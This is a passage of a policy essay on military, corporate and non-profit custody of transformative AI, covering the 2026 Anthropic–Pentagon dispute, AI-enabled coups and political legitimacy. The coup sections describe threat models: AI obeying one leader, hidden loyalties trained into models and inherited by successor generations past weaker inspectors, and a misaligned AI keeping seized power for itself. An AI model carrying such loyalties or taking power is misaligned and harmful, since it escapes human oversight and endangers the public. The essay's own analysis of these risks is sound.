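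Trade secrecy hides a firm's training data, methods, many of its test results and its near misses, but it is easier to get past than classification. A court can order a company to hand over a trade secret and can keep it confidential during the trial. Since 2016, federal law has also protected employees who confidentially give a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. An employee who gave classified files to a lawyer without a security clearance could go to prison.

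Companies can still use money to keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped the condition after journalists reported it. The press worked as a forum in that case, but only because someone who knew about the agreements was willing to talk.

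A company that works for the military may also escape some of the forums that usually hold it to account. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for design defects in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. If courts applied this rule to AI, moving a model into a military programme could protect its developer from lawsuits by people the model harmed. Those people might then have to sue the government, which can claim the state secrets privilege.

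### What can happen to a charity

Fewer bodies can hold a non-profit custodian to account than a military or a private firm. Its board can dismiss its managers, but it has no shareholders who can dismiss the board. In most American states, the attorney general supervises charities and can take their directors to court. The Internal Revenue Service can revoke their tax exemption. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission can suspend or remove trustees. These regulators are used to handling embezzlement and misspent donations, and few of them employ anyone who could judge whether an AI model is safe.

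American charities have to publish an annual tax return showing what they paid their leaders and how they spent their money. The return doesn't cover what their AI models can do, and freedom-of-information laws generally don't apply to charities. A charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue it. If its stated purpose is to benefit humanity, almost everyone has an interest in how it behaves but no way to demand an explanation.

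OpenAI is the best test so far of accountability under non-profit control. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but staff and investors got the decision reversed, so the board was a weak check on the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were more effective. They reviewed the company's restructuring for about a year and, in October 2025, allowed it only on conditions that included powers for its safety committee. They had this influence because OpenAI needed their cooperation to change its legal form. They might scrutinize a charity much less if it had no such need.

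### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested many of these forums. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

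In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged drafts for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He objected to surveillance because he believed AI made new kinds of it possible that existing law did not address.

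Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions, but Michael took it as a demand for a role in approving operations. Then an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

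On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to buy and the second that it is essential.

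Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The official justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed formal determinations under two separate laws the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive one of the two determinations until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

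### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

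The government's reasons changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude before or during an operation. But Anthropic has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk of future versions. In the end, government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and their only remaining complaint was that they could not trust the company.

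On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so with "noble intentions".

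Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's fears were reasonable. The majority thought they were, because Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms. The refusals are weak evidence about the military's version of Claude. Judge Lin had examined refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law also requires malicious intent.

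Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently, but the judges also disagreed about what had happened. Lin thought Hegseth had retaliated against public criticism. The majority in Washington thought he had simply reacted to the company's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures before the designation as harmless.

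Lin's reading of the motive seems more convincing. A customer that merely disliked a contract term could have bought from another company, and the government needed no extraordinary powers to do that, as an article in the legal publication Lawfare points out. It didn't need to forbid defence contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. But her reading doesn't settle whether the narrower exclusion was lawful, because the Pentagon may have had a reasonable worry as well as a grudge.

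On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It claims that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

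For now, Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban on Anthropic and the commercial boycott, but the Pentagon can still make contractors remove Claude from work they do for it. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. His complaint appears to conflict with RedState's account of the September ruling, in which Anthropic had permitted weapons development and objected to only two uses.

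### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who uses force badly but cannot remove Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. If every supplier could set its own conditions, the military would have to fight by the strictest supplier's rules. A refusal built into a model might also first appear in combat, when there is no time to negotiate.

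This argument is strongest when the military has no alternative. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and by September it had moved most of its classified work to them. With other suppliers available, a refusal delays the military and costs it money but doesn't stop it from doing anything. If one company held the only model capable of an essential task, its refusal would be a veto, and the case for overriding it would be much stronger.

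Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date or the customer interprets it in secret. American agencies have bought people's phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI might combine such records into a profile of every citizen, too large a task for a few analysts, without breaking any law written with human analysts in mind. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", is a Pentagon directive that a defence secretary can rewrite without asking Congress.

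The government has also interpreted surveillance law in secret. For years the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under one such reading of the Patriot Act. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the act had never authorised it. A supplier that had agreed in 2010 to "all lawful uses" could have helped with the programme while believing it was legal.

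Critics can reply that a company has no more right than an agency to decide what the law should be. That is a serious objection to a company that forces its view on everybody, but a supplier that declines to take part leaves Congress free to decide. Amodei's refusal on autonomous weapons may be temporary. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough, much as an aircraft maker might specify a maximum load, and better models could remove that objection. His reason for refusing mass surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a better model can be used to watch more people.

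### How each side looks as a custodian

The Pentagon explained itself poorly. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any milder measures. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Congress, which was the forum in Bovens's terms, did not ask for more information.

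The courts did better, although their power was limited. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the Washington judges in March to suspend the designation, and they refused in April after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference during an active war. A Lawfare article discusses a provision that might have kept the case out of court altogether. If the government limits what it discloses about a designation, the law appears to bar review by any federal court, though the article argues that Anthropic had several ways around this. Even so, a custodian has a strong reason to disclose less if doing so can reduce scrutiny.

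The Pentagon's reaction may also make future misconduct harder to detect. Groups representing government contractors told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. In Feaver's model, outsiders who speak up increase the chance of detection, so punishing them makes evasion more attractive.

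Anthropic kept its word at a cost that it told the court could reach several billion dollars in 2026 revenue under the full measures. But its restrictions were much weaker in practice than either side implied, because they existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see military users' prompts, enforce its terms technically, or withdraw a model once the Pentagon had it. If OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, as it says, it is better able to notice a violation.

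Nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to account for its choice of restrictions. It gave up most of them in private negotiations, and people who approve of the two it kept are relying on Amodei's judgement. They would have had no body to complain to if he had signed in February.

The public learned about the dispute because the Pentagon didn't own Claude. A separate company had terms to defend, a chief executive who could speak publicly, and the right to sue, so two courts examined the government's reasons. If the military had been the full custodian, a defence secretary could have approved both uses in a classified memorandum. Any officers who objected would have had to do so through their superiors.

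A civilian agency might not have resisted any better. The Treasury, the State Department, the body that licenses nuclear power stations and the civilian agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons all moved to drop Claude within days of Trump's post. Judge Lin later found that they had acted unlawfully. The first half of premise 5 is therefore true of American civilian agencies as well as the American military, since both answer to elected leaders. But when an elected leader misuses power, holding the custodian to account depends on people he cannot order to keep quiet.

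## Whether a military with advanced AI could seize power

The second half of premise 5 is that armed forces will not turn on their elected leaders. Every state with an army has to worry that they will, because a force strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to take it over. Feaver (2025) calls this the central concern of civil-military theory in *Right or Wrong?*. Keeping the army weak is a poor solution because it leaves the country open to foreign enemies.

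The danger of a military coup has always been limited because armies consist of people, who can refuse to take part. Advanced AI might remove that limit.

### Why coups need many people to cooperate

A small group of soldiers can carry out a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites one in Ghana in 1981 that took ten soldiers and one in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 that took 60. But groups this small can win only if the rest of the army doesn't stop them. Other officers have to guess quickly which side will win, and most want to join it. That is why plotters often seize the broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won.

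Coups fail when too many people refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev for three days, but elite units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, legislators voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out of the building.

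Suppose a plot to seize power needs the help of 50 officers, and each has an independent 95% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If machines could do the work of 45 of these officers, the plot would need only five officers, and the chance that all of them go along would rise to about 77%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer chances to fail.

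### How often coups happen

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents the standard dataset on coups. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military, or by other elites within the state, to remove the sitting chief executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. It records 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded.

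| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

Coup attempts were most common in the mid-1960s and became rarer afterwards, although 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. Powell and Thyne's current data provisionally include an attempt as recent as 29 August 2026, in Niger, but they warn that substantial revisions are coming. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a larger dataset, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, so the success rate there is also close to half.

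This doesn't mean that any group of officers has an even chance of taking power, because plotters usually act only when they expect to win. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots that never reached open action, including those that ended because nobody would join. Those plots are the best evidence of how much refusal matters.

Powell and Thyne also removed 52 takeovers by leaders already in office from their candidate list. Their figures show how often generals and other insiders try to overthrow a president, but not how often a president uses the generals to escape legal limits, as Yoon tried to do. A military custodian of AI would have to be safe against both dangers.

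### What advanced AI would change

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could replace the people whose refusal to take part now stops a coup. The systems they describe would be much more capable than those of 2025. They would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and could control robots able to replace soldiers.

As part of their argument, they cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-equivalent copies. The range is so wide that the estimate is only a rough guide, and copies without robots couldn't do physical tasks such as guarding a checkpoint. But even a million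 copies would be close to the 1.3 million people on active duty in the US armed forces.

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup more likely: AI systems that obey a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. The danger of each depends on who holds the technology.

### Machines that obey one leader

A developer could train an AI to follow one person's orders, even illegal ones. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Armies under pressure from a rival might rush robots into service after training them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which should take priority.

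The head of government is best placed to use military AI to seize power. A president who is also commander-in-chief can reasonably ask that military machines follow presidential orders, while a general would find it harder to explain why they should obey him. A company executive would still lack an army even if he replaced his staff with obedient AI to prevent a mass walkout like the one OpenAI's employees threatened in 2023.

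In principle, machines could also make coups harder. An AI that always refused illegal orders would be more dependable than a frightened conscript. But an AI usually knows less than a soldier about its situation, so it is easier to deceive. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a leader could use other AI systems to search for a legal argument that military machines would accept. If all the machines ran the same model, an argument that worked on one would probably work on all, whereas thousands of people in a human army might not believe it.

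### Hidden loyalties

An AI could also appear to serve the whole state while secretly working for one person. Researchers have already trained models that behave harmfully only when a particular signal appears. That behaviour is much cruder than a lasting loyalty, and Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 it would be very hard to put a hidden loyalty into a leading model without anyone noticing.

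They expect this to get easier once AI does most of the work of building new AI. An executive could order his company's AI systems to give the next generation a secret loyalty to him, and that generation could pass it on to its successors. An army might eventually buy machines designed by these systems. Its inspectors would be looking for a flaw that the supplier had introduced years earlier, and they might have weaker AI than the supplier.

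The danger of a hidden loyalty in a model is greatest with company executives, who control the training and can restrict what outsiders see. An army that only rents models has little chance to insert one. If the army took over the training, its officers could insert one, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check. A head of government would need help from someone inside the project, which would be easier to get if that person were a government employee.

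### Exclusive access

A small group with sole access to the strongest AI could use it to seize power in several ways. It could hack the army's machines, turning some against the government and disabling the rest. It could design and build weapons in secret, using robots instead of workers who might talk. Or it could stage a more conventional coup, for instance by taking control of an AI that advised the whole officer corps and using it to tell every officer at once that the coup had already succeeded.

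A military has the best excuse for exclusive access, because classification lets it lawfully keep a model from almost everyone. A model with no customers is easier to protect from theft, but it also leaves nobody outside with anything comparable. A head of government could cite national security to demand exclusive access for a few trusted officials. A company has to sell its models to earn money, so outsiders can usually use something close to its best work. This is only a partial safeguard, since staff can use a new model before customers do, and a company can withhold a model from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

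### Would a single Western project be worse?

If the American military took over all frontier AI, the West would have a single AI project. In a 2024 research note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson call it "very unclear" whether merging the projects would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power. Both also worked on the report on AI-enabled coups, so the two works are not independent evidence.

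A merger into a single project would concentrate power in three ways. The project would have no Western rivals with the skill and motive to expose misconduct. People outside it would have worse access to advanced AI, because no competitor would be pushing the project to sell it. The project would also be more closely tied to the government than several companies would be, partly because the president would give it far more attention than he can give each of them.

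Careful design could reduce these problems. For example, the government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbid the project from lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. Competing companies share their models because they would otherwise lose business, but a monopoly would share its models only because of a policy, which it could reverse once it was powerful enough.

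They don't think the benefits would make up for this. Western companies would race less against one another, but regulation could achieve some of that, and competition also gives companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might create a longer lead, which would give the project time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and a project that the government had justified as a way of beating China would be politically hard to stop. A single project would be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more valuable target.

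Hadshar and Davidson say they could be wrong if only a merged project can afford good enough security, if governments fail to regulate several companies, or if China is unable to speed up. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate of the risk that AI itself will escape human control and take over. They put this risk below 10% and note that many others put it higher.

Whether someone should support a merger can depend on how likely they think an AI takeover is. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger would remove a tenth of the takeover risk but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 10% should oppose the merger, because it would lower that risk by only one percentage point, while someone who puts it at 50% should support the merger, because it would lower the risk by five.

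Their analysis covers any centralised project, not only a military one. A military project would put the strongest AI and most of the country's weapons in the same organisation. A civilian agency would at least have to persuade soldiers to cooperate, although in the United States the president would be in charge of both the agency and the military. Hadshar and Davidson also think the difference between a good and a bad single project is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. Their verdict therefore counts against military custody, but not decisively.

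### What could still restrain officers

The most common reply is that professional officers would never allow a coup. American history supports this, although the country's tradition of civilian control was not inevitable. *Collections* (2025), an essay on the American civil-military relationship, dates that tradition's first firm step to March 1783. That month, officers at Newburgh, New York, angry about unpaid wages, discussed defying Congress until George Washington talked them out of it.

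Such norms can matter before any machine goes into service, because officers help decide what the military buys. Officers also have a selfish reason to reject robots that obey only the president, since those robots could replace them. But a president can dismiss officers, as the Trump administration did in February 2025 with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the top lawyers of the army and air force. The administration had the power to do this, and the dismissals are not evidence of a planned coup, but they show that a norm is a weak protection if it depends on a few people keeping their jobs.

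A second restraint is that the armed forces are divided. The American army, navy and air force have separate commanders, and state governors normally control the National Guard, so a plot in one service would risk a fight with the others. This protection would survive automation only if the services used AI from different developers. If they all relied on one model, a hidden loyalty or security flaw in that model could affect every service at once.

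Foreign enemies may also restrain an army. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the old paradox, that an army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, overlooks what happens after a coup. Officers who overthrow the government must then defeat the country's enemies themselves, so in the paper's model a stronger foreign threat makes the army more loyal. If that is right, a large lead in AI could weaken this restraint, because an army confident of beating any foreign enemy would have less to lose by turning on its own government.

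The risk of losing control of the AI could also deter plotters. A commenter on LessWrong's page *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to control it. A misaligned system might keep the power for itself. This would be a serious risk with the models of 2026. A plotter would need more obedience than OpenAI could get from GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved. But making AI more controllable would also make it more useful to a plotter.

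### Would companies be safer?

Keeping AI away from the military does not remove the danger that someone will use it to seize power. Governments can currently check a company's power by force, because police can arrest its executives and soldiers can occupy its data centres. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which this check fails. A company automates its own research, gets years ahead of everyone else and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of small drones, and nobody can stop him even though he was never elected.

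If the military held the strongest AI, it could at least stop such a company. But a government doesn't need to own the best model to prevent a private army. It can inspect factories, require several officials to approve weapons research, and make sure no company gets far ahead in secret.

Dividing AI among several weaker custodians gives more people the chance to misuse it and gives foreign agents more places to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Rivals in a close race may also skip the slow work of checking their models for hidden loyalties. On the other hand, custodians with similar models can test one another's systems, and none can easily overpower the rest. Several custodians are therefore probably safer against a coup than one, if somebody keeps the race between them under control.

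### How far ahead the AI would have to be

Some of these scenarios require one group to have far better AI than anyone else, while others do not.

| Route to power | Lead it requires |
|---|---|
| Military machines obey a leader's illegal orders | None over other developers, but the machines must be able to replace soldiers |
| Machines with a hidden loyalty pass inspection | A large lead over the inspectors, or control of the inspection |
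| Plotters break into the army's machines | A very large lead over the defenders in hacking |
| A company secretly builds its own army | A very large lead in almost everything, including manufacturing |
| A leader uses AI to win elections and weaken legal checks | A clear lead over the opposition's AI |

Hacking is the route closest to what current technology can do, since Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours. But finding a flaw does not give hackers control of an army, and no army has yet replaced most of its soldiers with machines that they could control. The company route requires the largest lead, so rivals with similar models would make it much harder.

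A leader who already commands the army needs the smallest lead in AI to seize power. If robots that would obey illegal orders replaced soldiers, soldiers could no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part, even if every developer had equally good AI. An army could deploy such robots using rented models as well as its own, so the danger depends partly on what it deploys, not only on what it holds. But a supplier of rented models might notice or object, while a military with full custody of the technology could train, approve and deploy the robots without asking anyone outside.

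The second half of premise 5 is therefore well supported for today's American military, which is staffed by people. That record is weak evidence of how a military would behave if machines had replaced most of its people, and full custody would make it easier for such a military to develop without outsiders noticing.

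## Who has the right to control transformative AI

Premise 6 is that armed forces have a right to control transformative AI, or at least a better one than private firms and non-profits. Even a military that always kept its information secure, never had an accident and never threatened its own government might not have that right.

### What legitimacy means

Being good at something doesn't give anyone the right to do it. Even the best surgeon in a hospital needs the patient's consent. Philosophers call the right to hold and use power legitimacy, and Allen Buchanan gave a standard account of it in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002). On his account, a government is legitimate if it does a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under its power, uses methods that respect those rights, and did not wrongly overthrow a legitimate government. Where a country has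 the institutions for democracy, its government also needs democratic authorisation. Buchanan's reason is that political power allows some people to coerce their moral equals, and he thinks giving everyone an equal say over who holds that power is the best way to reconcile coercion with equality.

The internment of Japanese Americans shows how legitimacy differs from legality, competence and popularity. In 1942 President Roosevelt, who had won three elections, authorised the army to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. The army did so within months. In a poll that March, 59% of Americans supported removing even the citizens, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the policy. The policy still fails Buchanan's test because the government imprisoned people for their ancestry, for which Congress apologised in 1988. So a government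 with a right to rule can lack the right to do a particular thing, and its army then lacks that right too.

Buchanan was writing about governments, which make and enforce laws, while a company that guards an AI's weights does neither. A firm needs only ordinary property rights to own most technology, such as a spreadsheet program, because owning it doesn't let the firm make decisions for other people. Transformative AI would be different if its custodian could decide things for people who had no way to refuse, such as how much risk of catastrophe everyone should run. The closer a custodian comes to that power, the more it needs a right like a government's. This requirement applies mostly to whoever decides how the AI is used. Someone who only guards the weights needs just an instruction from a body entitled to give it.

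### What companies and charities can claim

A company's claim to control its models rests on property. It built them with its investors' money, and its customers chose to pay for them. This is a strong claim against anyone who wants to take the models, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes for public use. But owning a dangerous thing does not include a right to endanger the neighbours, which is why someone who owns dynamite can't store it in a block of flats. A company may therefore have a right to sell access to its models without having a right to decide how much danger the public should accept.

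A non-profit can say that it works for humanity, but humanity didn't appoint it. Its trustees may be wiser and less greedy than a company's directors. That is a reason to expect good decisions from them, but it doesn't give them the right to impose those decisions on others.

### The democratic argument

The best argument for premise 6 is that decisions of this size belong to the public, that elected governments act for the public, and that militaries serve those governments.

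The first step is convincing for AI's gravest risks, though not for its everyday uses. An obvious objection to it is that nobody voted on railways or the internet, and both changed society enormously. The best reply comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, whose *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) contrasts democracy with guardianship, meaning rule by the people who know most. Dahl argued that decisions about nuclear weapons combine technical questions with moral ones, such as how many deaths a war aim can justify, and that experts have no special skill at answering the moral ones. Similarly, an engineer may be able to estimate the chance that a model escapes control, but has no special authority to say what chance is acceptable. In June 1945 four scientists advising the US government on the atomic bomb, including Robert Oppenheimer, said they had "no claim to special competence"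 in the political, social and military problems it raised.

The second step is weaker because people vote for candidates, not for AI policies, and someone who votes based on taxes also gets the winner's AI policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which about eight in ten American adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same survey, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

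That gap doesn't make his government illegitimate, because representatives don't have to follow every poll and the public often wants things that conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought the US had to develop it faster than China. A government could therefore claim public support whether it raced to develop AI or paused.

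Representative government usually copes with such conflicts because voters can remove a government that gets the balance wrong. But companies replace frontier models within months, while presidential elections come every four years, and some mistakes with AI may be irreversible. Voters could punish a government for losing control of a dangerous model, but only afterwards. Winning an election therefore gives a government only weak authority to make a decision that the next election can't undo. A law that Congress had debated in public would give it stronger authority.

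The third step is true of the United States, but civilian agencies such as the National Park Service also serve the elected government. A military's right to control AI would have to be delegated by the government, which could delegate the same right to a civilian agency or a licensed company. The democratic argument therefore supports giving elected government authority over the most dangerous uses of AI, but it doesn't support choosing the military to exercise that authority.

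### The private atomic bomb

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an essay with a thought experiment that makes the case against private control more vivid. The essay criticises Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but the firm has a financial interest in the matter because it has invested in OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and in Anduril, which makes weapons for the Pentagon.

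*AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, from a16z, imagines that in mid-1945 a private company called the McBombalds Corporation has built the atomic bomb. President Truman wants to buy its two finished bombs to avoid invading Japan, which planners project would cause millions of casualties. Oppenheimer, who runs the company, won't let him use them on cities. He offers a demonstration somewhere uninhabited, or a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it whenever it detects a population centre. The company keeps its own arsenal and can disable the switch.

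The essay concedes that the right response is not obvious and that the American government will not always be the most responsible custodian. But it argues that people who object to military control have to explain why someone else deserves the power.

Most readers will probably find McBombalds alarming, mainly because it keeps unrestricted bombs for itself rather than because it attaches conditions to the bombs it sells. If it sold Truman the restricted bombs and destroyed the rest, he would have fewer options than he wanted, but no private company could destroy a city. If it instead sold him unrestricted bombs and kept a few, he would have nothing to complain about as a customer, but the public would have much more to fear. A government could forbid companies to hold such weapons, but it would still have to choose who should hold them.

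The comparison with AI is fair in one respect, because an AI company keeps its own copy of the model and can remove the limits it sets for customers. But an AI company has no bombers, and its model is not only a weapon. A state could take away McBombalds' bombs without touching the fast-food half of its business, but taking an AI company's best model would remove the main product its customers pay for.

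The real events of 1945 also make the state's claim look less democratic than the story suggests. State ownership ensured that a politician decided whether to use the bomb, but it gave the public no say. Truman became president in April, when Roosevelt died, and received his first full briefing on the bomb nearly two weeks later. Voters had never heard of it, and neither had most members of Congress. In July, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The petition apparently never reached him.

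So the thought experiment is a good argument against giving a company final authority over a weapon that can destroy cities. It provides much less support for military custody, because the president who telephones Oppenheimer is a civilian and could give the bombs to a civilian agency instead.

### The same bomb under other governments

Suppose McBombalds were a Chinese company and the caller wanted the bombs for the People's Liberation Army. This army serves the Communist Party, which has never had to win a competitive national election. In June 1989 the party used the army to clear protesters from the streets of Beijing, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. A general who had refused to lead his troops into Beijing went to prison.

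Few of a16z's readers would want the Chinese company to hand over the bombs, so their answer to the original story depends on what they think of the American government, not on a general rule that states outrank companies. On Buchanan's account, a party that denies people basic rights cannot give its army a right that the party itself doesn't have. But the company may not be entitled to decide either, because nobody authorised it. In such a country, perhaps no candidate has a good claim, and we can only ask which would do the least harm.

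An elected government can also exceed its rights, for example by ignoring the courts. In May 1861, early in the Civil War, the US army was holding John Merryman, a suspected saboteur, in a fort in Baltimore. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered General George Cadwalader to bring him to court. The general refused, citing President Lincoln's authority, and the army turned away the marshal Taney sent next. Many historians defend Lincoln, who was facing a rebellion, and Congress later authorised such detentions. But when Cadwalader, serving an elected government, refused the order, Merryman had no one else to appeal to.

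The same army has also enforced court orders against elected politicians. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas tried to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock school that a federal court had opened to them, and President Eisenhower sent paratroopers so that they could attend. Courts have no troops, so the outcome in both cases depended on what the president wanted.

A military custodian of AI could face conflicting orders if a judge told it to stop using a model on citizens' emails and the president told it to continue. American officers swear to support the Constitution, not the president, so in principle they should obey the judge. An officer who obeyed the president would be serving an elected leader but acting without legal authority. The military's service to an elected government is therefore an incomplete argument for giving it custody, because that government must also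 accept legal limits.

The democratic argument is weakest when applied to people abroad. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a custodian that answers only to American voters is not accountable to almost everyone whom transformative AI would affect.

Nuclear testing shows that a democracy at peace can impose serious risks, through its lawful institutions, on people who cannot vote in its elections. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States set off 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The islanders had no vote in American elections. After a huge explosion in March 1954 covered inhabited islands with fallout, they petitioned the UN to stop the tests, but the tests continued for four more years. Fallout from the same explosion reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died that September.

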